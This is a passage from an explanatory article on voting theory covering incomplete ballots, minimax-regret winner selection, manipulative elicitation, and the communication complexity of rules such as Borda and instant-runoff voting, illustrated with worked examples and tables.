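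The official count shows one group of ballots whose missing rankings could have changed the result. When Maya Wiley was eliminated just before the final round, 130,384 of her votes moved to Garcia, 49,856 moved to Adams, and 74,488 ballots ranked neither finalist. Garcia received 72% of the votes that moved to a finalist. If the 74,488 had split the same way, Garcia would have gained about 33,000 votes on Adams, more than four times his winning margin. The limit of five names was not the cause. Enough voters had ranked fewer than five candidates that the model that respects the limit gave the same results.

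It is harder to know whether voters who stop early resemble those with the same first choice who continue. Wiley voters who liked Garcia had a good reason to rank her, so those who ranked neither finalist may have been more evenly divided than those who ranked one. But Garcia would not have needed as much support from them as she had from the other Wiley voters. If all the other exhausted ballots had split evenly, she would have needed about 55% of these 74,488 voters to win. The ballots do not show whether she had that much support among them, or how many of them had no preference between the finalists.

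In *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023) shortened real ballots to different lengths and compared the winners, which avoided having to guess what voters had left out. As long as each ballot kept at least two places, shortening rarely changed the winner. This suggests that lower rankings seldom decide such elections. But the deleted rankings came from people who had chosen to provide them, so the experiment gives little evidence about the preferences of people who stopped ranking on their own.

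### Scottish council elections

Missing rankings could change more results in elections with several seats. McCune and Naber (2026), in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, studied 1,070 Scottish council elections with 3,718 seats and about 5.5 million ballots. These elections use the single transferable vote, which extends IRV to several seats. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and any surplus votes transfer to other candidates. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated. Most of the elections had three or four seats and five to nine candidates. Voters could rank every candidate, but only 13% did, and 58% ranked fewer candidates than there were seats.

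In their most extreme test, McCune and Naber took the strongest losing candidate in each election and added that candidate in the next empty place on every ballot that had not ranked them. The candidate then won a seat in 745 elections (69.6%). When they added the two strongest losers instead, the winners changed in up to 754 elections. Other ways of completing the ballots could change still more results, so these figures are minimums for how many outcomes depended on the missing rankings.

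Their more realistic model fills in an incomplete ballot by copying the next choices of voters whose longer ballots begin with the same ranking. It adds one choice at a time and stops if there is no such ballot to copy. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* also copies from longer ballots to fill in those that name one candidate.

| Completion | Elections with a changed result | Share of elections | Share of seats |
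|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest loser added to every ballot that omits them | 745 | 69.6% | 20.0% |
| Gaps filled from similar ballots | 130 | 12.1% | 3.5% |

The share of elections affected falls by more than four-fifths but is still about one in eight. This figure isn't directly comparable with the results for the three American contests, because McCune and Naber count every election in which one particular way of filling in the missing rankings changes the winners, however narrowly, while Deshpande and colleagues estimate the probability of a change.

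The extreme completion requires every voter who omitted the strongest loser to rank that person next, which McCune and Naber consider highly unlikely. Many of the exhausted ballots also had little weight left, because they had already helped to elect someone and passed on only a fraction of a vote. By the last round, 27.9% of ballots were exhausted, but they accounted for only 7.1% of total voting weight.

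Some of these voters may not have had a next choice. In 35 of the 50 elections with the highest exhaustion rates, two Scottish National Party candidates competed for the last seat, and many voters may not have minded which of them won. Burnett and Kogan reject this explanation for the four American elections they studied, because the finalists differed so sharply. McCune and Naber reply that a centrist could still be indifferent between a far-left and a far-right candidate.

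Even a model based on similar ballots can miss differences between voters. McCune and Naber cite McCarty, who found much higher exhaustion rates in electorates with many ethnic and racial minority voters. People with the same first choice may therefore differ in how many candidates they rank and whom they would rank next. Knowing where each ballot was cast could help correct for this, but Scottish councils do not publish that information.

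### From a few candidates to thousands of proposals

These elections had two to thirty candidates, and most had fewer than ten. Voters usually ranked enough candidates to show which of the main contenders they preferred. In New York's mayoral primary, about 85% of the ballots counted in the first round ranked at least one of the two finalists.

In the consultation on the future of Europe, people judged about 16 of 4,366 proposals on average. If each of the 54,421 participants had judged 16 proposals chosen at random, an average of only 0.7 people would have judged both proposals in a given pair. Filling gaps from similar ballots would also fail, because there are about 19 million ways to choose a first and second favourite from 4,366 proposals. Even if every participant had ranked a top two, few would have had the same top two as anyone else. With this many options, a group needs to predict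 missing votes from looser similarities between people. The low rates of changed results in political elections are no evidence that such predictions would pick the right proposals.

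## Choosing an option before the outcome is settled

Sometimes a group has to choose before all the answers arrive. A necessary winner would be the obvious choice, but Lu and Boutilier (2011) point out in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* that there often isn't one. There may also be many possible winners, and Lu (2015) notes in a doctoral thesis that the concept of a possible winner gives no way to compare their quality. In the ten-voter Borda election, for example, it gives the group no basis for choosing between a and b.

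Lu and Boutilier propose choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. That option may not be the winner, or even the most likely winner, but the group knows the most points it could lose by choosing it.

### Maximum regret

The definitions come from *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020). Let s(x, v) be the score of option x in a complete profile v, and let p be a partial profile.

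- Pairwise maximum regret: PMR(x, w, p) = the largest value of s(w, v) − s(x, v) over all completions v of p
- Maximum regret: MR(x, p) = the largest value of PMR(x, w, p) over all options w
- Minimax regret: MMR(p) = the smallest value of MR(x, p) over all options x

Pairwise maximum regret is the largest number of points by which a particular rival, w, could finish ahead of x. It is negative if w cannot tie or beat x. Maximum regret is never negative because it is taken over all options, including x itself, which is always 0 points ahead of x.

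For the ten voters under Borda, the figures are:

| Option chosen | Largest lead of a | Largest lead of b | Largest lead of c | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| b | 5 | – | −2 | 5 |
| c | 13 | 12 | – | 13 |

Minimax regret is therefore 3, and the group should choose a. Each maximum comes from a different way of completing the seven ballots that name only a favourite:

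| Option chosen | 3 ballots with a first | 3 ballots with b first | 1 ballot with c first | Final scores (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, b, a | 11, 14, 5 |
| b | a, c, b | b, a, c | c, a, b | 15, 10, 5 |
| c | a, b, c | b, a, c | c, a, b | 15, 13, 2 |

A group that can accept a loss of 3 points can stop here. Otherwise, it needs more answers, and the same calculation can help pick the next question.

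### The worst completion of one ballot

Lu and Boutilier imagine an adversary who fills in the incomplete ballots to make the chosen option x score as badly as possible against a rival w. A scoring rule adds up scores across ballots, so the adversary can treat each ballot separately, as in Xia and Conitzer's test for necessary winners. Here the size of the total gap between the two options' scores matters as well as its sign. For the ten voters, the adversary checks 17 rankings (two for each of the seven incomplete ballots and one for each of the three complete ones) instead of all 128 ways to complete the full set of ballots.

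The adversary completes a ballot differently depending on what the voter has said about x and w. Suppose the rule is Borda and the five options are x, w, d, e and f.

| What the voter has said | Worst completion for x | w's points minus x's |
|---|---|---|
| x above d, and d above w | e, f, x, d, w | −2 |
| w above d, and d above x | w, d, e, f, x | +4 |
| d above w, and nothing about x | d, w, e, f, x | +3 |

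If the voter has ranked x above w, only the options the voter placed between them stay between them. If there are B such options, the ballot contributes −(B + 1).

If the voter has ranked w above x, every other option goes between them except those the voter ranked above w or below x. The ballot therefore contributes m − 1 minus the number of these exceptions.

If the voter has not compared x and w, even indirectly, the adversary puts w above x and applies the same formula. In the last row of the table, d must stay above w, so the contribution is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.

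Under scoring rules other than Borda, the points gap between x and w on a ballot that ranks x above w can also depend on their positions. Lu and Boutilier's algorithm therefore tries every way of dividing the free options between places above x and places below w. If the drop in points from one place to the next never increases down the ranking, as on the Formula 1 scale, this search is unnecessary. All the free options can go above x, because the gap is smallest near the bottom.

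### Zero regret and running times

Minimax regret is zero exactly when there is a necessary co-winner. If minimax regret is zero, some option x has a maximum regret of zero, so no option scores more than x in any completion, and x is a necessary co-winner. Conversely, a necessary co-winner has the top score in every completion, so its maximum regret is zero. Regret can't be negative, so minimax regret is also zero.

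Calculating maximum regret is at least as hard as testing for a necessary co-winner, because an option is a necessary co-winner exactly when its maximum regret is zero. The calculation is therefore coNP-hard for Copeland's rule and ranked pairs, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. (Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head majorities one at a time, from largest to smallest, and skips any that would create a cycle.) Lu and Boutilier give polynomial-time algorithms for several other rules. The last column shows how the running time grows, ignoring constant factors.

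| Rule | Steps to find minimax regret | With 20 options and 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules | nm³ | 8 million |
| Maximin | nm⁴ | 160 million |
| Bucklin | nm⁵ | 3.2 billion |
| Copeland, ranked pairs | coNP-hard | no known polynomial method |

For scoring rules, comparing one pair of options takes about nm steps, and there are about m² pairs. Maximin takes more steps because the score of an option x depends on its worst head-to-head contest, and the missing rankings affect which contest that is. The algorithm assumes that x does worst against one opponent, completes the ballots accordingly, and repeats this for every opponent.

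For each option, Bucklin's rule finds the smallest number k for which more than half of the voters rank that option in their top k. The option with the lowest k wins. To see how far w could finish ahead of x, the algorithm checks whether w can have a majority within a given number of places while x still has none within a larger number. Some ballots that rank x above w can help with either goal but not both, because moving free options above x pushes x down, while moving them below w lifts w up. The algorithm counts these ballots to check whether there are enough to meet both goals.

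### A choice that cannot win

Choosing by regret can produce a surprising result. Lu and Boutilier describe an election under 2-approval, which gives one point to each voter's top two options, where the option with the smallest maximum regret cannot win in any completion. Here is their example with 41 voters:

| Voters | What they have said |
|---|---|
| 10 | a and b are the top two |
| 10 | c and b are the top two |
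| 21 | a above d, c above e, and both a and c above b |

Option b gets 20 points from the first two groups and none from the third, where a and c always rank above it. Every ballot in the third group has a or c in first place, so one of them gets at least 11 of that group's 21 points. That option already has 10 points, so it finishes with at least 21 and b always loses.

| Option chosen | Its range of scores | Worst completion | Maximum regret |
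|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 31 | c and e are the top two on all 21 ballots | 21 |
| b | 20 | a is in the top two on all 21 ballots | 11 |
| c | 10 to 31 | a and d are the top two on all 21 ballots | 21 |

Lu and Boutilier do not see this as a problem. They describe b as a compromise with a much higher guaranteed score than a or c. They say a group that insists on a possible winner could choose the one with the smallest maximum regret. In this example, a and c would tie.

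But b is a poor choice if all completions are equally likely. Each of the 21 ballots has 16 possible completions, and 14 of those 16 put a in the top two. On average a would score about 28 points, against 20 for b, and the chance that a would score less than b is about one in 700,000.

This calculation assumes that the voters are independent, and they might not be. If c and e belong to the same party, for instance, all 21 voters could be its supporters. But b wouldn't be the best choice on average under any other set of probabilities either. Each of the 21 ballots gives a point to a or c or both, so the scores of a and c always add up to at least 41. A coin toss between them would therefore have an expected score of at least 20.5 in every completion, which is more than b ever gets. Choosing b makes sense only if the group is willing to give up some points on average to avoid the risk of choosing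 an option that scores only 10.

This cannot happen under plurality if every ballot either names a favourite or is blank. The option with the most first places then has the smallest maximum regret, and it wins if all the blank ballots go to it.

### When the worst case is unlikely

Maximum regret depends on the worst completion, however improbable. If the ten-voter group chooses a and each unknown pair is a coin toss, a finishes 3 points behind in only one of the 128 completions. Its average loss is about 0.24 points, compared with 1.24 for b. In *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, Bonanno refers to the "extreme pessimism" of the minimax regret criterion and extends the criterion to less pessimistic decision-makers.

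In the ten-voter election, regret and probability both favour a, but they can also disagree. In the final round of New York's 2021 mayoral primary, Eric Adams led Kathryn Garcia by 7,197 votes, and 140,202 ballots ranked neither of them. Suppose we score each finalist by the number of voters who prefer them to the other. If everyone who ranked neither finalist preferred Garcia, she would win by 133,005 votes, which is the maximum regret of choosing Adams. The maximum regret of choosing Garcia is 147,399, so regret favours Adams.

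With two options, this method always picks the current leader, because it assumes the worst case, in which every missing vote goes to the option the group did not choose. The method ignores evidence about how the missing votes would split. In this primary, Garcia was the likely winner under the completion models that used voters' first choices.

In regret's defence, those models relied on an assumption that the ballots could not confirm, and the models that ignored first choices favoured Adams. A regret bound needs no such assumption and holds even if voters who stop ranking early differ greatly from those who continue. But ignoring good evidence about the missing rankings can lead to a worse choice. Doucette, Larson and Cohen, in *Conventional Machine Learning for Social Choice*, instead predict the missing parts of ballots from patterns in the completed parts. Lu and Boutilier suggest combining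 the two approaches, using a probability model to help plan the questions and regret to judge the resulting choice.

### Points as a measure of quality

Using regret also means treating a voting rule's points as a measure of how good an option is for the group. Lu and Boutilier acknowledge that any rule can be given a score of 1 for the winner and 0 for every other option. With that score, a, b and c would all have a maximum regret of 1 in the ten-voter Borda election, since each loses in some completion. The method therefore needs a score that does more than identify the winner. Lu and Boutilier reply that the rules they study all have natural scores of this kind. But Lu names the single transferable vote as a rule without one, and the same is true of IRV.

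Even a natural score can be hard to interpret. In the worst case for a, b wins the ten-voter election by 14 points to 11, yet five voters prefer a to b and five prefer b to a. Option b is ahead only because three of its supporters rank c between b and a. Under Borda, this counts as a stronger preference for b over a than ranking the two next to each other. These three voters may have that stronger preference, but they might also consider all three options almost equally good.

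*Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* (2014) makes a similar point about individual voters who want to minimise their own regret. Their best vote may depend on how much they like each candidate, which a ranking does not show. (Distortion, which a later section covers, measures the loss in voters' utility instead of in points.)

### Choosing the questions to choose the winner

Whoever controls the questions can also exploit the method, even if every voter answers truthfully. *Manipulative Elicitation* (Dey, 2017) shows that a person who knows the voters' full rankings can make almost any option the only one with the smallest maximum regret. They do this by asking each voter only about the options that voter ranks below the option this person wants to win.

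Suppose the organiser wants c to win under Borda among the ten voters, and the nine voters who put a or b first all rank c last. The organiser asks the tenth voter to compare c with a and b, and asks the other nine nothing. The partial profile now contains one ballot with c first and nine blank ballots. Option c is guaranteed 2 points, while a and b could each still be last on every ballot.

| Option chosen | Worst completion | Maximum regret |
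|---|---|---|
| a | c first and a last on all ten ballots | 20 |
| b | c first and b last on all ten ballots | 20 |
| c | a first and c last on the nine blank ballots, c, a, b on the other | 17 |

The method now selects c, which could not win in any completion of the original ballots. Dey's proof uses the same idea. Since the partial profile contains only comparisons that the favoured option wins, that option could still be first on every ballot, with any given rival last. Each rival therefore has the largest maximum regret possible. The favoured option's maximum regret is smaller, as long as its true score is above the worst possible score. The attack works for all scoring rules, maximin, Copeland and Bucklin.

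As a defence, Dey proposes requiring a minimum number of voters to compare each pair of options. Finding a set of questions that makes the favoured option win then becomes NP-complete under plurality, veto, Borda, maximin, Copeland and Bucklin. This protection is limited because a particular election may still be easy to manipulate.

A simpler safeguard is to delay the choice until maximum regret is low. Option c was chosen with a maximum regret of 17 out of a possible 20, which shows that the group knew almost nothing. If the group refuses to choose until maximum regret is at most 3, for example, selective questions cannot make it accept an option more than 3 points behind the true winner. This bound relies on truthful answers, and Lu and Boutilier note that their methods do not account for voters who answer strategically.

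### Choosing several options

A group may also want to choose a set of options, such as a few dishes for a shared meal. Lu and Boutilier extend regret to this case with the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which gives each voter the Borda points of their favourite option in the set and picks the set with the highest total. A set's maximum regret is the most points by which any other set of the permitted size could beat it.

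In one example, three voters choose two of four options. Two voters rank a, b, c in that order but have not placed d. The third has said only that c is better than a and that b is better than d. The best pair is a and d, with a maximum regret of 2. Although no voter has ranked d above anything, including it helps because the first two voters might like it best. The pair a and b could lose 3 points, one for each voter, if the first two put d first and the third puts c first.

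Finding the best set becomes impractical as the set gets larger. Even calculating the maximum regret of a single set is NP-complete. Lu and Boutilier therefore use a greedy method that adds one option at a time, each time picking the one with the least maximum regret given those already in the set. In tests with 100 voters, using rankings of sushi and of candidates in an Irish election, it almost always found the best set of three or four options. With 40 simulated voters, choosing 8 of 50 options took 6.3 seconds on average.

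A set with low regret gives close to the highest possible total satisfaction, but it may not represent groups of voters in proportion to their size. In *Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information*, Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2026) aim for proportional representation instead. Under their standard, if at least 30% of voters approve of the same candidate who was not elected to a ten-seat committee, at least one of those voters must approve of three or more elected members. To meet this standard with few questions to voters, they assume that each voter has an acceptable range on every issue and approves of the candidates who fall within all of these ranges.

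## How much voters must communicate in the worst case

A group that wants to be certain of the true winner has to keep asking voters questions until no missing answer could change the result. Communication complexity is the number of bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, that voters must send to reach that point in the worst case under the best questioning protocol.

The protocol can adapt each question to earlier answers. Only the bits that voters send count, so the system can send voters any amount of information without adding to the count. In *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, de Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026) argue that, unlike computation, which burdens a machine, communication burdens voters, who may give up or answer carelessly if the system asks too much.

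Naming one of 20 options takes log 20, or about 4.3 bits (logarithms here are to base 2). Ranking all 20 takes log(20!), or about 61 bits. In practice an answer must use a whole number of bits, so naming one option takes five.

Bits are only a rough measure of a voter's effort. Choosing a favourite from 20 proposals may mean reading all of them, while comparing two means reading only those two. Conitzer (2009) points out in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* that people have to work out what they prefer before they can answer, and that even a software agent may have to solve a hard problem to answer one question.

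### Fooling sets

Any working protocol gives an upper limit on how much voters must communicate in the worst case. A lower limit is harder to prove because it has to apply to every possible protocol. The usual method is to build a fooling set.

Suppose three voters choose between a and b by majority. Option a wins by two votes to one in three profiles:

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
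| P | a | a | b |
| Q | a | b | a |
| R | b | a | a |

A protocol that receives exactly the same answers in P and Q fails when voter 2 votes as in Q and voter 3 votes as in P, which gives the votes a, b, b. Each voter hears the same questions as before and gives the same answers, so the protocol again elects a, even though b has two votes. A correct protocol must therefore receive different answers in P and Q, and the same argument works for the other two pairs. Three different sets of answers require at least log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so the protocol needs at least two bits.

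A fooling set is a collection of profiles that all have the same winner, but where we can combine any two profiles, taking each voter's preferences from one or the other, to produce a different winner. If a fooling set contains F profiles, every correct protocol needs at least log F bits in the worst case.

We can improve the bound for the three voters by adding the three profiles that b wins by two to one. These form another fooling set, and the same answers cannot elect both a and b. The protocol must therefore distinguish at least six cases, which takes three bits, and asking each voter for a vote takes exactly three. With 101 voters, the profiles that a wins by 51 to 50 alone show that any protocol needs at least 98 bits, or almost one per voter.

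### From one name to a full ranking

*Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) gives a protocol and a lower bound for each of eleven rules. For every rule except maximin and IRV, the two match, so the amount of communication needed is known up to a constant factor. An amount "of order n log m", for example, stays between two fixed multiples of n log m as the election grows.

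The table includes the later result for IRV. The last column shows the most communication a simple protocol needs, averaged over the voters and not rounded up.

| Rule | Order of the cost | What voters send | Bits per voter with 20 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | n log m | a favourite | 4.3 |
| Plurality with runoff | n log m | a favourite, then a choice between two finalists | 5.3 |
| IRV | n (log m)² | a new favourite whenever the old one drops out | 9.7 |
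| Knockout cup (voting tree) | nm | a choice in each of 19 contests | 19 |
| Bucklin | nm | the options in their top half, then a narrower range | 40 |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | nm log m | a full ranking | 61 |

Bucklin's rule looks for the smallest k such that a majority of voters rank some option in their top k. Voters can find k by repeated halving. Each voter first marks which of the m options are in the top half of their ranking, which takes one bit per option. If a majority of voters marked the same option, k is in the top half of the ranking, and otherwise it is in the bottom half. Voters then split only that half in two, and repeat until they find k. Each round takes half as many bits as the one before, so each voter sends m + m/2 + m/4 + ... bits, which is less than 2m.

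Under Borda, no protocol can do much better than collecting full rankings. To see why, suppose there are two voters and three options, and a wins all ties. In one profile the ballots are a, b, c and c, b, a. In another they are a, c, b and b, c, a. All three options get 2 points in both profiles, so a wins. But if we combine the first ballot of the first profile with the second ballot of the second, we get a, b, c and b, c, a, and b wins with 3 points.

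The same argument works with any number of options and any even number of voters. In each pair of voters, one ranks a first and the other options in some order, and the other voter reverses that ranking. Every option then gets the same total, and changing one ballot puts some rival ahead of a. Each pair can use any of the (m−1)! orders, so with 20 options the voters must send at least 28 bits each on average. Sending a full ranking takes 61 bits, so a protocol might halve the communication, but none could reduce it to the level of IRV.

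Conitzer and Sandholm's lower bounds hold even if the questioner already knows all the ballots and only has to prove to someone else who won. On the worst profiles, that proof is long, so under Borda even the best choice of questions would require a lot of communication.

### Instant-runoff voting

In Conitzer and Sandholm's protocol for IRV, voters reveal their rankings one option at a time. Every voter first names a favourite. When IRV eliminates an option, only that option's supporters name their next favourite among the remaining options. De Panafieu and colleagues add that the protocol can stop as soon as an option has a majority.

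This takes little communication because the option with the fewest votes cannot have more than an average share. With 20 options left, at most a twentieth of the voters have to answer again. With 19 left, it is at most a nineteenth, and so on down to a third. These fractions add up to about 2.1, so voters name at most 3.1 options each on average, including their first choice. With 100 options, the limit is 4.7. This limit grows in proportion to log m, and each name takes up to log m bits, so the total communication is at most of order n (log m)².

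Conitzer and Sandholm's lower bound for IRV was only of order n log m, the same as for plurality. For about two decades, nobody knew whether a protocol that needed much less communication was possible. In May 2026, de Panafieu and colleagues proved that it is not, by constructing a larger fooling set.

Their smallest example has six voters and three options, here called A, B and C. If options tie for the fewest votes, the one last in alphabetical order drops out.

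| Voter | First profile | Second profile | First profile with voter 4 from the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 2 | A, C, B | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 4 | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 5 | C, A, B | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| 6 | C, B, A | C, B, A | C, B, A |

In the first two profiles, each option has two first places, so C drops out. One of its votes goes to A and the other to B, which leaves them tied at three, and A wins the tie. In the mixed profile, B has only one first place, so it drops out and its vote goes to C, which beats A four to two.

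The fooling set contains all 180 distinct ways to assign the first profile's six ballots to the voters, so any protocol needs at least eight bits. The protocol in which voters give one name at a time uses 14 bits, with two from each voter for a first choice and one from each of C's two supporters for a second choice.

For larger elections, de Panafieu and colleagues start with profiles in which every possible ranking is equally common, so the options tie in every round and drop out in reverse alphabetical order. IRV never uses some parts of a ballot. With five options, for instance, the ballots C > E > D > A > B and C > A > B > D > E both count for C until it drops out and then for A. A fooling set cannot contain two profiles that differ only in these unused parts, because mixing them would never change the winner.

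The construction therefore replaces all ballots that IRV treats alike with a single version. This version places the options that IRV does not check so that those later in the alphabet are as high as possible. This does not change the original count. But if an option is eliminated too early in a mixed profile, its votes go to an option that should already have been eliminated, which then wins.

The resulting set is large enough to prove that IRV requires on the order of n (log m)² bits of communication. With five options and 120 voters, it requires about 3.2 bits per voter, and the protocol uses at most 3.5 before rounding. Naming one favourite takes 2.3 bits, and giving a full ranking takes 6.9. The result doesn't depend on how IRV breaks ties, and it also holds for the single transferable vote with a fixed number of seats.

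The construction works only when the number of voters is a multiple of m!, which is 120 for five options but about 2.4 quintillion for 20. The theorem describes how the amount of communication grows, and voters in an election of ordinary size might still be able to communicate somewhat less. De Panafieu and colleagues suggest working out exactly how much communication small elections need.

They also recommend building the protocol into online voting platforms. Voters would have to stay online or come back when their favourite drops out, which is unrealistic for a large public election but may be reasonable for a small group.

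### What the ten voters still have to answer

The ten voters in the running example have already named their favourites, so they have completed the first step of the IRV protocol. Those answers are enough to determine the plurality winner, but IRV, Copeland's rule and maximin need one more answer, from the voter who chose c.

Borda needs more answers, because b could still finish 3 points ahead of a. If the voter who chose c ranks a second, b's largest possible lead falls by 2 points. Each of the other six incomplete ballots can reduce it by 1. Two favourable answers, including one from the voter who chose c, can therefore establish a as a necessary co-winner. Establishing a as the sole winner takes at least three.

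The answers may be less helpful. Suppose the voter who chose c puts b second, and two of the next five answers favour a while three favour b. Option a could still tie with b or lose by a point, so the group has to ask the seventh voter too.

| Rule | Fewest answers to make a a certain co-winner | Fewest answers to make a the sole winner | Most answers needed to settle the result |
|---|---|---|---|
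| Plurality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IRV, Copeland, maximin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Borda | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Copeland's rule requires as much communication as Borda in the worst case, but here it needs only one answer. With three options and these first choices, both a and b are certain to beat c, so only the majority contest between a and b is undecided.

### When the options lie on a line

All these lower bounds assume that a voter could have any of the m! rankings. If preferences are single-peaked, there are only 2^(m−1) possible rankings. With 20 options, a ranking then contains 19 bits of information instead of 61.

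Conitzer shows how to find a voter's favourite by repeatedly comparing neighbouring options. Suppose the options are the eight whole temperatures from 16 to 23 degrees, and the voter's favourite is 21. The voter first compares 19 and 20 and prefers 20, which rules out 19 and everything below it. The voter then compares 21 and 22 and prefers 21, which leaves only 20 and 21. A third comparison, between those two, identifies 21 as the favourite.

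With 20 options, five comparisons are enough to find each voter's favourite. If the number of voters is odd, we can identify the Condorcet winner from these favourites alone, so Copeland's rule, for example, now requires only order n log m communication.

Other rules, such as Borda, also use the lower places. If the favourite is 21, the second choice must be 20 or 22, so one comparison identifies it. The third choice is again one of the two nearest remaining temperatures, and so on until one side runs out. Finding the whole ranking takes at most m − 2 + ⌈log m⌉ comparisons, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 20 options this is 23, compared with at least 62 for an arbitrary ranking.

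These savings depend on what information the system has about the options. If it has one other voter's full ranking but not the options' order on the line, Conitzer's method takes at most 4m − 6 comparisons for m options. With 20 options, this is 74, which is no better than sorting them without any assumption. With 100 options, it is 394, compared with at least 525 for sorting.

Knowing the options' exact positions helps much more if voters rank options by distance from their own position. Comparing two options then shows which side of their midpoint the voter is on. Twenty options have at most 190 midpoints, so eight comparisons are enough to find the full ranking. But voters may not rank options by distance, even when the options are numbers. Conitzer gives the example of someone who wants a budget to be as large as possible up to 500 and thinks any larger budget is worse than none. This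 person's preferences are single-peaked, but they do not depend only on how far a budget is from 500.

Single-peaked preferences also reduce how much voters must communicate under IRV. After naming a favourite, a voter whose option drops out only has to say whether their next choice is to the left or to the right, which takes one bit. De Panafieu and colleagues prove that the communication required falls to order n log m and that no protocol can improve on this order. They give an example with 18 voters and five options, here called a to e from left to right.

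| Step | Votes for a, b, c, d, e | Bits sent |
|---|---|---|
| All voters name a favourite | 4, 2, 5, 4, 3 | 54 |
| b drops out, and both its voters say "left" | 6, –, 5, 4, 3 | 2 |
| e drops out, and its voters can only move left to d | 6, –, 5, 7, – | 0 |
| c drops out, two voters say "left" and three "right" | 8, –, –, 10, – | 5 |

Option d wins after voters send 61 bits. Without the assumption, full rankings would take 126 bits, or seven per voter. The median favourite, c, beats d head to head by 11 votes to 7 but is eliminated before the final round. The assumption reduces the communication both rules need, but they can still choose different winners.

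Conitzer knew of no empirical studies of how often voters' preferences are single-peaked, and considered the assumption more plausible for budgets than for political candidates, whose personality or position on unrelated issues may matter. Methods that rely on the assumption to ask fewer questions may not reveal when it is false. Someone who likes both 18 and 23 degrees but dislikes everything in between would still give answers that fit a single peak, because these methods skip the comparisons that would show otherwise.

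### Close votes and ordinary votes

The profiles that require so much communication are extremely close elections. In the Borda argument, every option has the same total score, and in the fooling set for IRV, every option has the same number of first-place votes. These profiles show that no protocol can keep communication low in every possible election, but not how often elections require this much communication.

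Most groups may need to communicate much less than the worst case requires. Lang describes a protocol, studied by Kalech and colleagues, that asks all voters for their favourite, then their second choice, and so on, until there is a necessary winner. In practice it saves a lot of communication, even under rules that require nearly full rankings in the worst case. De Panafieu and colleagues report that Ayadi and colleagues improved the IRV protocol's performance in practice without changing how much communication it requires in the worst case.

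Even the easiest election requires a minimum number of answers. If 101 voters choose between two options and all prefer a, the system still needs 51 answers to be certain that a wins, because after 50 the other 51 voters could all prefer b. A group can stop earlier if it accepts a choice that is probably the best or close to it.

Upper bounds are useful for planning because they hold however people vote. The organiser of an IRV vote among 20 options can promise that voters will name at most about three options each on average, although a voter whose favourites keep dropping out may have to name many more. The competitive ratio measures how well a system chooses its questions. It is the number of queries the system makes divided by the fewest that would, in hindsight, have been enough on the same ballots. For example, if a is the sole Borda winner among the ten voters, three answers may be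 enough to prove it, but a system that asks the wrong people first could need all seven.

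## Choosing which question to ask next

A system that asks one question at a time works in a loop. It first checks what the answers so far have settled, for example by testing for a necessary winner or calculating minimax regret. It stops if the result meets the group's standard, which might be a certain winner, a small enough maximum regret or a high enough probability. Otherwise, it chooses a voter and a query, then adds the answer and anything that follows from it to that voter's ballot. The number of questions it asks depends on which voters and queries it chooses.

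### Choosing with perfect foresight

Finding the shortest route to a settled result is hard even for someone who already knows how everyone will vote. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Vote Elicitation* (2002), consider a system that collects whole ballots and wants to ask as few people as possible. They prove that deciding whether some set of k ballots settles the result is NP-complete under Borda, Copeland, maximin and approval voting. (In approval voting, voters approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins.)

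Their proof for approval voting uses exact cover by 3-sets, the puzzle that Xia and Conitzer used for possible winners. Suppose the puzzle has six items and four triples. Each triple becomes a ballot that approves its three items and another option, w. Two more ballots approve only w, so w wins with six approvals. The question is whether knowing four of the six ballots is enough to prove that w wins.

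Four ballots can settle the winner if two of the triples have no item in common. The system collects the ballots for those two triples and the two that approve only w. Option w then has four approvals and no item has more than one, so the two missing ballots cannot change the winner. But if every two triples overlap, any four ballots include two that approve the same item. Option w is then at most two approvals ahead of that item, and the missing ballots could produce a tie. The system therefore has to solve the puzzle to choose the right voters.

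Plurality is an exception. If the system knew in advance how everyone would vote, it would ask the winner's supporters first and, if that didn't settle the result, take turns asking supporters of each rival. By contrast, Conitzer and Sandholm prove that under IRV it is NP-complete to decide whether even one missing ballot could prevent a given option from winning.

A more modest aim is to find the questions that could affect the outcome. Ding and Lin, in *Voting with Partial Information*, define a deciding set for an option as a set of comparisons whose answers always determine whether that option wins. They prove that each option has a unique minimal deciding set, so the system can ignore any comparison outside it. Under plurality and veto, the system can find this set in polynomial time.

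For the ten voters under Borda, all seven unknown comparisons belong to the minimal deciding set for a, because for each one, some answers to the other six make a's victory depend on it. A list of questions fixed in advance must therefore include all seven. The system can ask fewer only by adapting to the answers it receives.

### The current solution strategy

Lu and Boutilier propose a practical method called the current solution strategy. It focuses on x, the option with the smallest maximum regret, and w, the rival that could beat x by the most points. Unless an answer reduces w's largest possible lead over x, minimax regret can fall only if another option replaces x. For each voter, the strategy finds the comparison that would reduce this lead the most if the answer favoured x. It then puts the question to the voter whose answer could reduce the lead the most.

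The strategy chooses the next comparison based on what the voter has already said. If the voter has not compared x and w, it asks which they prefer. If the voter ranks x above w, it asks about another option that might belong between them, because each option between them puts x further ahead on that ballot. If the voter ranks w above x, it asks a question that might show that some option does not belong between them.

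For the ten voters, x is a and w is b, which could finish 3 points ahead.

| Voters | Question | Answer that favours a | Reduction in b's largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with a first | b or c? | c | 1 |
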